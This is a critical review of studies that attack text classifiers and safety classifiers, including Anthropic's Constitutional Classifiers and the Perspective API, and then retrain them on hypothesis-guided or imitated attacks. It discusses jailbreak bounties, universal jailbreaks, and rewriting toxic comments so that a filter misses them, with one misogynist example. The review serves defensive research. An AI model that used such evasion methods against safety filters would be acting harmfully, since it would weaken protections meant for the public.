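5. **Retraining.** The researchers add the new texts to the training set, retrain the classifier, attack the test set and count the high-confidence errors.

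Each prompt or survey question showed only one pair of texts, which made abstraction hard because a single pair can't reveal what it shares with other errors. The crowdworkers' instructions may have made this worse. One of the two example answers said only that "story" had been replaced with a synonym, "narrative", and didn't explain why that edit would fool a classifier.

The extrapolations in the example also have problems. Replacing "bad" with "evil" is another swap of one negative word for a similar one, so it may belong to the blind spot the person had already described. GPT-3.5's "hypocrite" is further from that blind spot, but the text it wrote from this idea mostly describes how a character deceives his friends. The text contains little opinion of the film, so it is hard to label as positive or negative.

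The researchers did not test the hypotheses before using them. They could have run each new text through the classifier to see whether it caused a confident error, but their filters checked only that the text had at least 40 characters and was similar enough to the training data, and their surveys included attention checks. We therefore don't know how many of the new texts fell in a blind spot, or how many had the right label. The researchers also did not use the hypotheses to guide further attacks.

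### Tasks, targets and the comparison method

The experiment covered three tasks, each with two labels. MRPC asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, IMDB asks whether a film review is positive or negative, and QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The target classifiers were BERT, with 110 million parameters, and Llama 2 7B, with 7 billion, both trained for each task. The three tasks, two classifiers and two attacks give twelve configurations.

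The new texts amounted to 2% of each training set, or 73 texts for MRPC, 500 for IMDB and 2,095 for QNLI. Half came from abstraction and half from extrapolation. GPT-3.5 wrote all the hypotheses and texts in one arm of the experiment, and 168 crowdworkers wrote them in the other. The crowdworkers got two worked examples, but GPT-3.5 got none because examples tended to make its texts too similar to one another.

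The researchers read 100 randomly chosen altered texts and found none whose true label had changed. With a sample that size, the true rate of label changes could still be as high as about 3%. In Jin and colleagues' study of TextFooler, outside judges found possible label changes in 8 to 15% of cases.

The researchers used relabelling as the comparison method. They took altered texts that had fooled the classifier, labelled them correctly and added them to the training set. Relabelling uses the attack's results without a hypothesis, so it is a sensible baseline for measuring what the hypotheses contribute.

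Lippmann and colleagues gave relabelling the same budget of 2%, but they probably didn't have enough errors to use all of it on QNLI with Llama 2. The two attacks produced only 879 and 952 high-confidence errors on the test set, and the validation set is the same size. Unless the researchers repeated errors or found more elsewhere, they had fewer than half of the 2,095 texts the budget allowed. Relabelling had its smallest effects in these two configurations.

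### How far the error counts fell

The table gives the number of high-confidence errors under attack before retraining, and the percentage by which each method reduced it.

| Task, target and attack | Errors before | Relabelling | GPT-3.5's texts | People's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, BERT, TextFooler | 952 | 4.3% | 10.6% | 56.1% |
| MRPC, BERT, DeepWordBug | 936 | 4.1% | 5.8% | 14.3% |
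| MRPC, Llama 2, TextFooler | 301 | 8.0% | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| MRPC, Llama 2, DeepWordBug | 293 | 8.5% | 44.0% | 52.2% |
| IMDB, BERT, TextFooler | 1,882 | 8.0% | 34.1% | 19.3% |
| IMDB, BERT, DeepWordBug | 1,682 | 3.6% | 13.9% | 16.1% |
| IMDB, Llama 2, TextFooler | 892 | 12.4% | 32.3% | 26.2% |
| IMDB, Llama 2, DeepWordBug | 810 | 8.4% | 14.9% | 13.3% |
| QNLI, BERT, TextFooler | 1,923 | 6.6% | 20.1% | rose 5.5% |
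| QNLI, BERT, DeepWordBug | 2,597 | 26.6% | 32.8% | 10.5% |
| QNLI, Llama 2, TextFooler | 879 | 2.6% | 15.7% | 2.5% |
| QNLI, Llama 2, DeepWordBug | 952 | 2.4% | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| **Unweighted mean** | | **8.0%** | **23.4%** | **21.7%** |

Lippmann and colleagues report different averages, a reduction of 22.37% with GPT-3.5's texts and 15.78% with people's, and conclude that the model was more effective overall. They appear to have added up the errors before calculating percentages. For BERT with GPT-3.5's texts, this gives 22.74%, the figure they report. Adding up the errors across all twelve configurations gives reductions of 22.4% and 15.4%, close to the published averages.

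Pooling gives more weight to the configurations with the most errors. QNLI accounts for 45% of the errors before retraining and MRPC for only 18%, mainly because MRPC's test set is much smaller. People did best on MRPC and worst on QNLI, so pooling makes them look worse. If each configuration counts equally, GPT-3.5's lead shrinks from about seven percentage points to less than two.

Lippmann (2026) makes the same correction in a later version of the study, included in his doctoral dissertation, *Synthetic Data for Robust Language Modeling*. He reprints the same error counts but gives the averages as 23.43% and 21.68%. The introduction to the experiment still has the old figures.

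However, the near-tie depends on the first row of the table. Without that row, people's average falls to 18.6% and GPT-3.5's rises to 24.6%. The results also differ widely between tasks. On MRPC, people's texts reduced errors by 44% and GPT-3.5's by 28%. The reductions were 19% and 24% on IMDB, and 3% and 19% on QNLI.

The researchers found that several crowdworkers had misunderstood the QNLI task, which probably explains much of the poor result. The filters let their answers through because the workers were trying in good faith. Relabelling did better on average than people's texts on this task.

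People sometimes noticed things that GPT-3.5 missed. In one text, an attack had changed "June 15" to "John 15", and a crowdworker recognised a reference to the Bible. Lippmann and colleagues suggest that a few insights like this can reduce errors substantially, but they did not measure the effect of any single hypothesis. They also did not check whether the classifier was responding to the biblical meaning or to the loss of the word "June".

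The GPT-3.5 arm cost $46 and the human arm $1,072, which buys about 89 hours of work at the stated wage of $12 an hour. The three tasks required 2,668 new texts, so people had about two minutes for each text and the hypothesis behind it, or 30 seconds if they wrote separate texts for each target and attack. A study that gave people more time, or hired people who already understood the tasks, would cost more but might get better hypotheses.

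Accuracy on unaltered texts stayed within one percentage point of its original value with both kinds of written text. The researchers describe this as no decrease, but accuracy fell in 22 of the 24 comparisons in the main table, by half a point on average, so the small loss is probably real.

The table also gives only one count per configuration, with no measure of how much results vary between training runs. The original BERT model's accuracy on unaltered film reviews is 94.84% in the TextFooler column and 95.40% in the DeepWordBug column, although neither measurement involves an attack. These are probably two separately trained copies of the model. If so, retraining on the same data can change accuracy by about half a point, and it may change the error counts too.

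### Blind spots planted on purpose

In the main experiment, nobody knew the true blind spots. In an appendix experiment, Lippmann and colleagues created known ones by removing reviews from the IMDB training data. They chose 600 positive and 600 negative words at random from published lists, and removed the reviews that contained the positive words, the negative words, or half of each. They then trained an LSTM on the remaining reviews. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads text word by word, and it starts with no knowledge of language.

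The researchers wrote the hypotheses themselves, describing precisely the gaps they had created. ChatGPT then wrote film-review sentences to match them. This experiment tests whether text based on a correct hypothesis can reduce errors, but not whether anyone could have found that hypothesis from the attack's results.

The appendix includes two control LSTMs, one trained on all 25,000 training reviews and the other on a random 2,500, about as many as were used to train the models with planted blind spots.

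| Training data | Reviews | High-confidence errors before and after | Reduction | Successful attacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 25,000 | 1,725 → 784 | 54.6% | 82.22% → 82.21% |
| Random subset | 2,500 | 3,785 → 2,593 | 31.5% | 78.56% → 78.58% |
| Positive words removed | 2,439 | 4,607 → 1,201 | 73.9% | 75.02% → 73.12% |
| Negative words removed | 3,138 | 4,394 → 845 | 80.8% | 76.64% → 77.35% |
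| Half of each removed | 2,438 | 9,231 → 2,331 | 74.7% | 73.94% → 74.01% |

Errors fell by 74 to 81% in the three models with planted blind spots, but by only 31% in the model trained on a random subset. This difference is some evidence that accurate hypotheses help, but the appendix does not give the number of sentences added to each model's training data, so unequal amounts of new text could also explain it.

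The planted blind spots were also unusually broad. Excluding the chosen words removed 87 to 90% of the training reviews, so they covered most of the reviews the model would encounter. A weakness that affects a small share of inputs would be harder to describe, and this result doesn't show that the method can repair one.

The model trained on the complete training set had no planted blind spot for a hypothesis to describe, but its high-confidence errors still fell by more than half after retraining. TextFooler succeeded as often as before, at 82.2%. That rate would have dropped if retraining had taught the model to classify the altered reviews correctly.

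### Lower confidence or fewer mistakes

After retraining, a high-confidence error disappears from the count if the classifier gives the right label, or if it still gives the wrong label but with a confidence below 0.65.

To separate these effects, let N be the number of test inputs, a the classifier's accuracy before the attack, s the attack success rate among inputs it had right, and h the share of successful attacks that produce a confidence of at least 0.65. If only successful attacks count, then:

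high-confidence errors = N × a × s × h

Correcting errors lowers s, and reducing confidence in wrong answers lowers h. When TextFooler was used to attack Llama 2 on MRPC, N was 1,725. Before retraining, a was 0.908 and s was 0.687, so about 1,077 attacks succeeded. Of these, 301 produced high-confidence errors, so h was 28%.

After retraining on people's texts, a was 0.902 and s was 0.695, which gives about 1,082 successful attacks. Only 144 of these were high-confidence errors, so h was 13%. The 52% reduction in high-confidence errors came entirely from the classifier's lower confidence, because the attack fooled it slightly more often than before.

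The largest reduction in the study follows the same pattern. When the researchers retrained BERT on MRPC with people's texts, high-confidence errors under TextFooler fell from 952 to 418. The share of successful attacks that produced high-confidence errors dropped from 93% to 43%. By the same calculation, successful attacks fell only from about 1,021 to 961.

An appendix with detailed attack statistics makes it possible to check the other configurations. These are unweighted means over all twelve:

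| Measure | Original | GPT-3.5's texts | People's texts | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 74.7% | 72.9% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| Accuracy under attack | 12.6% | 15.2% | 14.2% | 13.2% |
| Words altered by the attack | 7.4% | 8.4% | 10.1% | 8.3% |

Attack success fell by 1.8 percentage points with texts written by GPT-3.5 and by 0.5 points with texts written by people. High-confidence errors fell by more than a fifth with both. In eight of the twelve configurations, the texts written by people reduced high-confidence errors but the attack success rate rose.

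High-confidence errors rose in only one configuration, BERT on QNLI trained with people's texts and attacked with TextFooler. There the attack success rate fell from 87.4% to 78.8%, and accuracy under attack rose from 8.9% to 14.9%. Lippmann and colleagues treat this as a case in which poor human data made the classifier less robust, although by these two measures it resisted the attack better. The mistakes it did make were more likely to be made with high confidence.

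These statistics need some caution because they are inconsistent. DeepWordBug reduced the original BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 95.4% to 9.5%, so the attack must have succeeded on about 90% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly, but the appendix gives the success rate as 59.4%. By either measure, the rate of mistakes under attack fell by no more than about 3% on average, far less than the number of high-confidence errors did.

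Some results suggest a small real improvement. Accuracy under attack rose by 2.6 points after training on GPT-3.5's texts, and attacks had to alter more words to succeed, especially after training on people's texts. But altering more words also makes it more likely that the true label has changed, so the classifier may have been right in some of the cases counted as successful attacks.

The counts may also exaggerate the benefit because TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes. If retraining lowers the confidence in a wrong label from 0.68 to 0.62, one more word swap might raise it above 0.65 again. An attack that kept swapping words until confidence reached the threshold would show whether confident errors had become harder to produce or TextFooler was stopping before it reached them.

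Lower confidence in wrong answers is still useful if a person reviews the low-confidence cases. But retraining may also have lowered the classifier's confidence in correct answers, which would send more of those to the reviewer. Lippmann and colleagues say that retraining improved calibration, but calibration also depends on confidence in correct predictions, and their plots cover only misclassified texts.

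A much simpler way to lower confidence is to divide all the classifier's log-odds by the same number above 1, which changes no labels and needs no hypotheses, new texts or retraining. For a two-label classifier, a confidence of c corresponds to log-odds of ln(c / (1 − c)). With a divisor of 1.5, a confidence of 0.70 becomes 0.64, and wrong answers with confidence between 0.65 and about 0.72 no longer count as high-confidence errors. A fair test would choose the divisor on validation data and then measure whether the written texts reduce high-confidence errors any further.

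Synthetic text can improve calibration on its own. *Fill In The Gaps* (2024) used Llama 2 to write extra training text meant to bring classifiers' confidence closer to their accuracy, and offers a proof that calibration errors and misclassifications can fall together. So a drop in overconfidence after adding synthetic text is not by itself evidence that the text targeted a blind spot.

### The missing comparisons

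The most important missing control is an equal amount of ordinary synthetic text. The researchers could have used GPT-3.5 to generate 500 labelled film reviews, without any errors or hypotheses in the prompt, and retrained the classifiers on those. Relabelling can't replace this control. It adds altered copies of existing texts, whereas the main method adds new ones, so any advantage over relabelling could come from the hypotheses or from the new text.

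Two existing results suggest that new text alone could have a large effect. In ToxiGen, ordinary GPT-3 text produced most of the improvement on human-written posts. The LSTM without planted blind spots lost 55% of its high-confidence errors. A second control would retrain on the original data with nothing added, to measure how much of the change comes from retraining itself.

In the dissertation, Lippmann rightly asks how well targeted synthetic data works "compared to untargeted data augmentation approaches", but relabelling is the only comparison method in the main blind-spot experiment. Lippmann also predicts that the blind spots identified by a model or person will match experts' assessments of the classifier's weaknesses. The experiment's results don't include that comparison.

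The study doesn't separate the effects of abstraction and extrapolation either. Every retrained classifier received equal parts of both kinds of text, so all of the benefit could have come from one of them. This matters because the researchers' main argument against relabelling is that it only addresses blind spots already found, while extrapolation can reach others. To test that, they would need to train a separate classifier on each kind of text and measure errors on inputs unlike those the attack had found.

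An attack that was not used to find the original errors would provide such inputs. The retrained classifiers have different accuracies in the TextFooler and DeepWordBug columns, so the researchers seem to have trained a separate classifier for each attack and tested it with the same attack. They could have tested each classifier with the other attack with little extra work. If training on hypotheses about word replacements also protected a classifier from misspellings, the hypotheses would have captured something more general than patterns specific to one attack.

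Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Single Word Change Is All You Need*. Their defence against attacks that change one word reduced the success rate of their own attack by 30.4% on one classifier and 21.2% on another. It also reduced the success rates of existing attacks that change several words. Because they measured success rates, lower confidence alone could not produce their result.

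Lippmann and colleagues also aimed to reduce a classifier's blind spots on unaltered texts, but they counted high-confidence errors only on altered ones. For unaltered texts, they reported only accuracy. A classifier could become less confident on strangely worded reviews and still be just as confidently wrong about ordinary sarcastic ones.

No replication with newer models appears to have been published, and the 2026 dissertation still uses BERT, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. A newer language model would probably misinterpret fewer pairs and write more varied text. But if it were still given one error at a time and never tested its explanations on the classifier, it would have no more evidence than GPT-3.5 had about why the classifier failed.

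## Retraining on imitated and agent-written attacks

A program can learn what successful attacks have in common without anyone describing it. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) trained a text generator on attacks that people had written, then used its output to retrain the target classifier. More recent projects give the attacker explicit hypotheses or written categories. With either approach, the retrained classifier may resist only the kinds of attack it trained on.

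### Imitating attacks that people wrote

Sinha and colleagues ran their main test on ANLI, a collection of textual entailment problems. Each problem is a pair of texts, labeled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. People wrote the second text to fool a classifier, over three rounds, with stronger classifiers in the second and third. Sinha and colleagues used only the 16,900 attacks from the first round, which had targeted BERT-Large, a bigger version of BERT. They retrained BERT-Large and tested it on attacks from all three rounds.

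Both generators are built from T5, a language model about as good at this task as BERT-Large, so that any gain would not come from a more capable model's knowledge. Direct imitation takes a first text and a label and learns to write the second text that a person wrote for them. ICE (imitation plus controlled exploration) adds a small classifier that uses T5's internal activations to steer each new word towards the intended label. ICE mostly recombines phrases it has seen. For example, it combined a sentence about population growth in Nassau County with one about the Crystal Mountain Resort to produce "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016."

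For comparison, the researchers retrained BERT-Large on the output of TextFooler and of BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to pick replacement words. They also trained both of their own generators on ordinary entailment data instead of human attacks. This second comparison is close to the control that Lippmann and colleagues left out, which is synthetic text not based on the attacks.

| Synthetic text added to the training data | Accuracy, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
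|---|---|---|---|
| None (first-round human attacks only) | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Direct imitation of ordinary data | 22.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| ICE on ordinary data | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Direct imitation of human attacks | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| ICE on human attacks | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Imitating human attacks raised accuracy on the two later rounds by 7 to 11 percentage points, far more than any other method. But this only took the classifier from no better than random guessing, which gets a third of the answers right with three labels, to somewhat better. ICE on ordinary data scored four points above the baseline in round 3, but random guessing would do about as well in every round.

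The results for hate speech are weaker. On the round of attacks that the generators had learned from, AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.84 with direct imitation and to 0.83 with ICE. On the two later rounds, ICE raised AUC by 0.02, about one standard error, and direct imitation lowered it by 0.01.

Sinha and colleagues also read 100 generated entailment examples from each of three methods and checked their labels. The labels were right for 78% of ICE's examples, 51% of TextFooler's and only 39% of direct imitation's, which is barely above chance. Yet direct imitation improved the classifier nearly as much as ICE did. Mostly wrong labels seem unlikely to teach a classifier to reason about entailment, so it may have learned which phrases crowdworkers tend to use with each label. That pattern could persist across rounds because the same procedure produced them all. Testing the classifier on attacks collected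 another way would help settle this.

A high attack success rate did not make attacks useful for training either. Among correctly labeled examples, those from TextFooler fooled the classifier 98% of the time, compared with 87% for direct imitation and 88% for ICE. But training on TextFooler's output cut accuracy on first-round human attacks by 20 points.

The researchers then varied the number of human attacks available to the direct-imitation generator. The classifier reached about 36% on both later rounds when the generator had 1,024 attacks, but did worse than the baseline when it had 100. The classifier had still trained on all 16,900 attacks, so this experiment doesn't show that a developer could start with only a thousand.

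Retraining also lowered accuracy on ordinary entailment problems, and nobody collected new attacks against the retrained classifiers. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because current language models can write attacks from a description without training on human examples.

### Agents that test a new hypothesis with each attack

In the single-author preprint *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) uses language models to attack activation probes. A probe is a small classifier whose inputs are a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a conversation. The model computes these numbers anyway, so running a probe takes almost no extra compute. One probe detects high-stakes situations, another replies that could harm someone, and a third whether a reply follows the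 user's instruction. The test data are fourteen collections of conversations.

The loop works as follows.

1. **Start.** A language model writes 50 labelled conversations, and Checkervarty trains a probe on them.
2. **Attack.** The same language model receives a description of the probe's labels and of the type of error to aim for. It writes a batch of conversations, each of which has to test a different hypothesis about what the probe gets wrong.
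3. **Judge.** Another model, GPT-5.1, labels each conversation on its merits and gives a confidence from 1 to 10. An attack succeeds if the probe's label differs from the judge's in the intended direction.
4. **Summarise.** The judge condenses successful and failed attempts into a short list of insights and notes when a line of attack is exhausted. After each iteration it also lists the failures that retraining now covers, the kinds of conversation the probe already handles, and the regions still unexplored.
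5. **Retrain.** Successes with a judge confidence of at least 7 go into the training data, except for the fifth whose labels are easiest to predict from word counts. Each one gets a twin, edited as little as possible to reverse its true label, so that the probe can't rely on the topic. Checkervarty then trains a new probe on these conversations and all the earlier ones.

Each iteration involves about 150 attempts per type of error and yields 10 to 60 usable successes. The loop runs ten times.

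This resembles the one-query-per-hypothesis strategy from the search model above and shares its drawback, since one success can't establish a blind spot. The attackers see the judge's summary but no scores or past attempts. No arm gives them scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether more detailed feedback would help.

The two arms differ in what the attacker and judge know about the test data. In one, they know only the concept that the probe should detect. In the other, they also receive a paragraph describing the kinds of conversation in the test collections. The table gives AUC averaged over four attacking models. The last two rows average the published results for the same four models when they wrote 590 conversations with no attack.

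| Training data | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set of 50 conversations | 0.850 | 0.876 | 0.742 |
| Ten iterations of attacks, concept only | 0.859 | 0.888 | 0.785 |
| Ten iterations of attacks, test data described | 0.902 | 0.878 | 0.867 |
| 590 conversations without attacks, concept only | 0.877 | 0.887 | 0.712 |
| 590 conversations without attacks, test data described | 0.933 | 0.891 | 0.841 |

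Retraining on attacks made with the description raised AUC by 0.12 for the instruction probe and 0.05 for the high-stakes probe. Without the description, the gains were about 0.04 and 0.01. The attackers did much better when told which kinds of conversation to explore, but some of the difference may come from the judge, which received the same description and may have labelled more accurately as a result.

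For two of the three probes, training on conversations written plainly from the same description worked better than training on the attacks. The attacks did better for the instruction probe, but their first 50 conversations were unusually good, giving an AUC of 0.742, compared with 0.712 from 590 conversations written separately from the same kind of prompt. For each concept, the best set of plainly written conversations matched or beat every arm of the attack experiment.

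Adding successful attacks to the training set could make a probe worse. When Checkervarty added the pooled successes of three attackers given only the concept, the high-stakes probe's AUC was 0.12 lower than with the attackers' starting sets alone. Attackers look for unusual conversations, so a training set with many of their successes may misrepresent the conversations a probe normally encounters.

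### Transfer between kinds of example

Checkervarty's main finding concerns how much training data a probe needs. To measure this, the preprint fits a curve to the probe's AUC as the number of training examples n grows:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k is the curve's steepness. The probe has made half of its eventual gain at n = m, so m measures how much data it needs. The next table gives the median m for conversations written by language models. A "kind" is the type of conversation found in one test collection.

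| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| m when all training examples are of the tested kind | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| m when training examples are a mix of all kinds | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| AUC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Probes easily learn any single kind of example, whichever concept they detect. The instruction probe needs far more mixed data because examples of one kind of failure help little with the others. These failures include refusing needlessly and answering an earlier question when the user has asked a new one. A probe trained on real examples of needless refusals was close to chance on every other kind of instruction failure. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other, since training on the other kinds gave 85% of the usual gain on refusals.

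The preprint offers a rule for estimating the extra data a mixed set needs. If there are K kinds and T is the AUC in the last row of the table, the multiplier is

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

R is 1 when transfer is perfect (T = 1) and K when there is no transfer (T = 0.5, which is chance). For real instruction data, K is 6 and T is 0.59, so the rule gives an R of 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. For instruction data from language models, it gives 3.0, about half the measured value, so the rule is only a rough guide.

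Poor transfer could explain why the description helped attackers most on the instruction probe. If fixing one kind of failure doesn't fix the others, an attacker has to find each kind separately, and the description lists them. But the instruction probe also started with the lowest AUC, so it had the most room to improve. Three concepts are too few to tell these explanations apart. The transfer tests used ordinary conversations, so they don't directly measure whether resistance to one attack carries over to another.

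### Written categories and attacks in a production safeguard

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, trains classifiers to block conversations that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These classifiers must withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to reveal information its safeguards are meant to block. The developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question about a subject.

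Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a written list of harmful and harmless categories, which they call a "constitution". A language model without safety training writes prompts and responses for each category. Programs then translate and paraphrase this text and apply known jailbreak techniques to it. In a separate step called automated red teaming, a language model reads descriptions of known techniques and writes new attacks on the same subjects. The training data also include a large pool of harmless prompts.

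This is a hypothesis-first design, although the categories are not full hypotheses, because they direct the search to a subject without predicting which inputs the classifier will get wrong. The harmless categories, such as school chemistry, come closest to such a prediction, because they are topics that a crude classifier would probably block.

Sharma and colleagues first had people attack a prototype. An estimated 183 active participants spent roughly 4,700 hours on it (90% interval about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and blocking that much makes attacks easier to stop.

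A later version, trained on a constitution about chemical weapons, raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more compute. It blocked 95% of 5,681 automated attacks, compared with 14% for Claude without the classifiers. These attacks used techniques and text changes absent from the data augmentation. However, the participants never attacked this version, so the evidence that the classifiers resist human attackers comes from a different system than the evidence that they add few refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later mentioned that a bug bounty on the first generation had found one universal jailbreak.

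Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers became more robust with more training data and more ways of altering it. Their main experiments don't include a classifier trained without automated red teaming, so the contribution of automated red teaming is unknown. They warn from experience that low-quality attacks may make a classifier worse, and advise checking that each attack gets a harmful answer from an unguarded model. This check is a form of label preservation, because the label "harmful" is wrong if the rewriting has removed the harmful request.

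In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system. In the final version, an activation probe screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which assesses each response together with its prompt. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

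| System | Vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost relative to first generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for prompt and response | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

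The final version saves a lot of compute, adding only roughly 1% to what the model itself uses, according to Anthropic. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic describes, which compares 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the first-generation design, it refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third.

The small counts also limit the evidence for greater robustness. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the rewards, the protected model and some of the questions between tests. Results also depend on who attacks. Participants in the bounty found no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

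None of this provides much evidence about attack-guided training data, because the main changes were to the classifiers' design. Cunningham and colleagues list better training data from automated red teaming as future work.

### Resistance to attacks outside the training data

As with the replacement rules, repeating the training attacks can't show whether a retrained classifier resists other attacks. In early experiments with a different defence, Sharma and colleagues trained a language model not to comply with attacks that had succeeded, but the improvement did not reliably carry over from ordinary text to computer code. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely on synthetic tests alone can overfit to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular attacks by people.

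Testing a retrained classifier on attacks it has never seen can still overstate its improvement if people wrote those attacks against an earlier model. Suppose a classifier has ten equally common blind spots, and attackers find four of them. Retraining fixes those four but creates two new ones. The classifier now makes no errors on other attacks from the same four blind spots, but it still has eight blind spots. The later ANLI rounds are a better test because people wrote them against different models, but they still can't reveal weaknesses that retraining introduced.

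Only new attacks on the retrained classifier can show whether retraining made it harder to evade, and they need a comparison. A developer could retrain one copy of the classifier on attacks guided by hypotheses and another on the same amount of ordinary synthetic text, then randomly assign attackers to the copies without telling them which one they have. At least one kind of attack should be new to both copies. The developer would also have to measure false alarms, since a classifier can resist attacks by blocking nearly everything. Sinha and colleagues used ordinary synthetic text as a control but did not test new attacks. Anthropic's teams did test new attacks, but without that control.

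## Tests in which the kinds of error are known in advance

A developer who has found four blind spots can't tell whether the classifier has five or fifty. The attack success rate doesn't help, because it includes repeated hits on the same blind spot. Measuring what share of the blind spots a search finds requires knowing all of them. Nobody knows this for a classifier in ordinary use, and Plumb and colleagues note that nobody could realistically list every describable group of photographs in a dataset and check each one.

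Researchers therefore decide beforehand what there is to find. They may leave one kind of input out of the examples a search starts from and check whether the search still reaches it. They may also plant a fault in the classifier, or label groups of inputs and test whether a program can recover them. Lippmann and colleagues also planted blind spots, but their experiment did not require anyone to find them.

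### Recall and the joint rate

The recall of known failures is the number of known failures that a search finds, divided by the number that exist. The difficulty is deciding what counts as finding one. Plumb and colleagues studied tools that return groups of images, and they set two conditions. A returned group G belongs to a blind spot B if

|G ∩ B| / |G| ≥ λ

so that most of the group lies inside the blind spot. The tool has found B if the groups that belong to B together contain at least a share λ of its images. They set λ to 0.8. Suppose a classifier fails on 100 photographs of elephants with people, and a tool returns a group of 50 images that includes 45 of them. The group belongs to the blind spot, since 90% of it lies inside, but it covers only 45% of the blind spot, so the tool has not yet found it. A second group that adds 40 more of the photographs would bring the coverage to 85%,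 which is enough.

The best of four tools found 88% of the planted blind spots on simple synthetic pictures of squares and circles. The best result on real photographs was 48%, even though the researchers had lowered λ to 0.5. All the tools did worse on the synthetic pictures when the classifier had more blind spots, and they often merged several into one group. Real classifiers may well have more than the one to three blind spots that Plumb and colleagues planted.

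The researchers planted blind spots by mislabelling training images, but in the main set of photograph experiments only 65 of 90 classifiers learned all the intended ones. They also could not calculate a rate of false discoveries on photographs, because an apparent false discovery might be a blind spot that had arisen naturally.

Methods that write new inputs need a different measure, the joint rate, which is the share of generated inputs that both fool the target classifier and belong to the kind held back from the search. Both conditions are needed because a program can easily meet one without finding a new kind of error. If threats are held back, for example, it can reword known insults until one fools the classifier, or write blatant threats that the classifier catches.

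### Holding back a kind of toxic comment

In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) measured the joint rate for attacks on the Perspective API, a public service that scores how toxic a comment is. They used CivilComments, a collection of forum posts in which crowdworkers had marked five kinds of toxicity: insults, threats, obscenity, sexually explicit content and identity attacks, which target a group such as a sex or religion. The researchers held back each kind in turn, chose 25 toxic comments without that label as seeds, and had several programs rewrite them.

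Their own method, Discover-Adapt, uses the language model PaLM 2 with its safety filters switched off.

1. **Discover.** PaLM 2 proposes subtypes of toxicity. In one version it reads the seed comment and lists five reasons why someone could consider it toxic. In another it sees no comment and lists the 25 main subtypes found on forums, such as trolling, racism and misogyny. The program then uses all 25 or a sample of five.
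2. **Adapt.** PaLM 2 rewrites the seed so that it expresses one of the subtypes and its toxicity is harder to detect.
3. **Score.** The researchers send the result to Perspective to see whether it passes as harmless. They also ask PaLM 2 a yes-or-no question, such as whether the comment contains a threat.

In one published example, the seed is a sneering comment that the reader probably prefers Hitler, and the subtype is misogyny. The rewritten comment supposes that the reader wants to abolish equality and return to the 1950s, with women in the kitchen. Perspective missed it, and Lal and colleagues present it as a successful identity attack made from a seed that was not an identity attack. But elsewhere in the paper they classify the same seed as an identity attack. If it is one, the rewritten comment was not a new kind of attack.

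Discover-Adapt is a hypothesis-first method, but its hypotheses are about kinds of toxicity, not about which kinds Perspective will miss. It also does not use Perspective's output to guide the next rewrite.

The comparison methods include WordNet substitution, which replaces words with synonyms from a thesaurus, and Polyjuice, which uses the older language model GPT-2 to make eight kinds of edit, such as negating a sentence or inserting a phrase. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of comments that fooled Perspective, the percentage that PaLM 2 assigned to the held-back kind, and the percentage that met both conditions.

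| Kind held back | WordNet | Polyjuice | Discover-Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | 6.0 / 10.0 / **0.0** | 43.6 / 7.4 / **2.8** | 21.6 / 26.0 / **5.0** |
| Sexually explicit | 20.0 / 16.0 / **0.0** | 46.2 / 8.1 / **0.0** | 31.5 / 14.1 / **3.5** |
| Insult | 16.0 / 24.0 / **0.0** | 35.1 / 5.1 / **0.0** | 26.2 / 18.5 / **3.6** |
| Obscene | 18.0 / 34.0 / **2.0** | 47.8 / 13.8 / **0.8** | 32.4 / 17.6 / **1.2** |
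| Threat | 12.0 / 18.0 / **0.0** | 48.6 / 13.2 / **5.4** | 21.6 / 14.0 / **2.6** |

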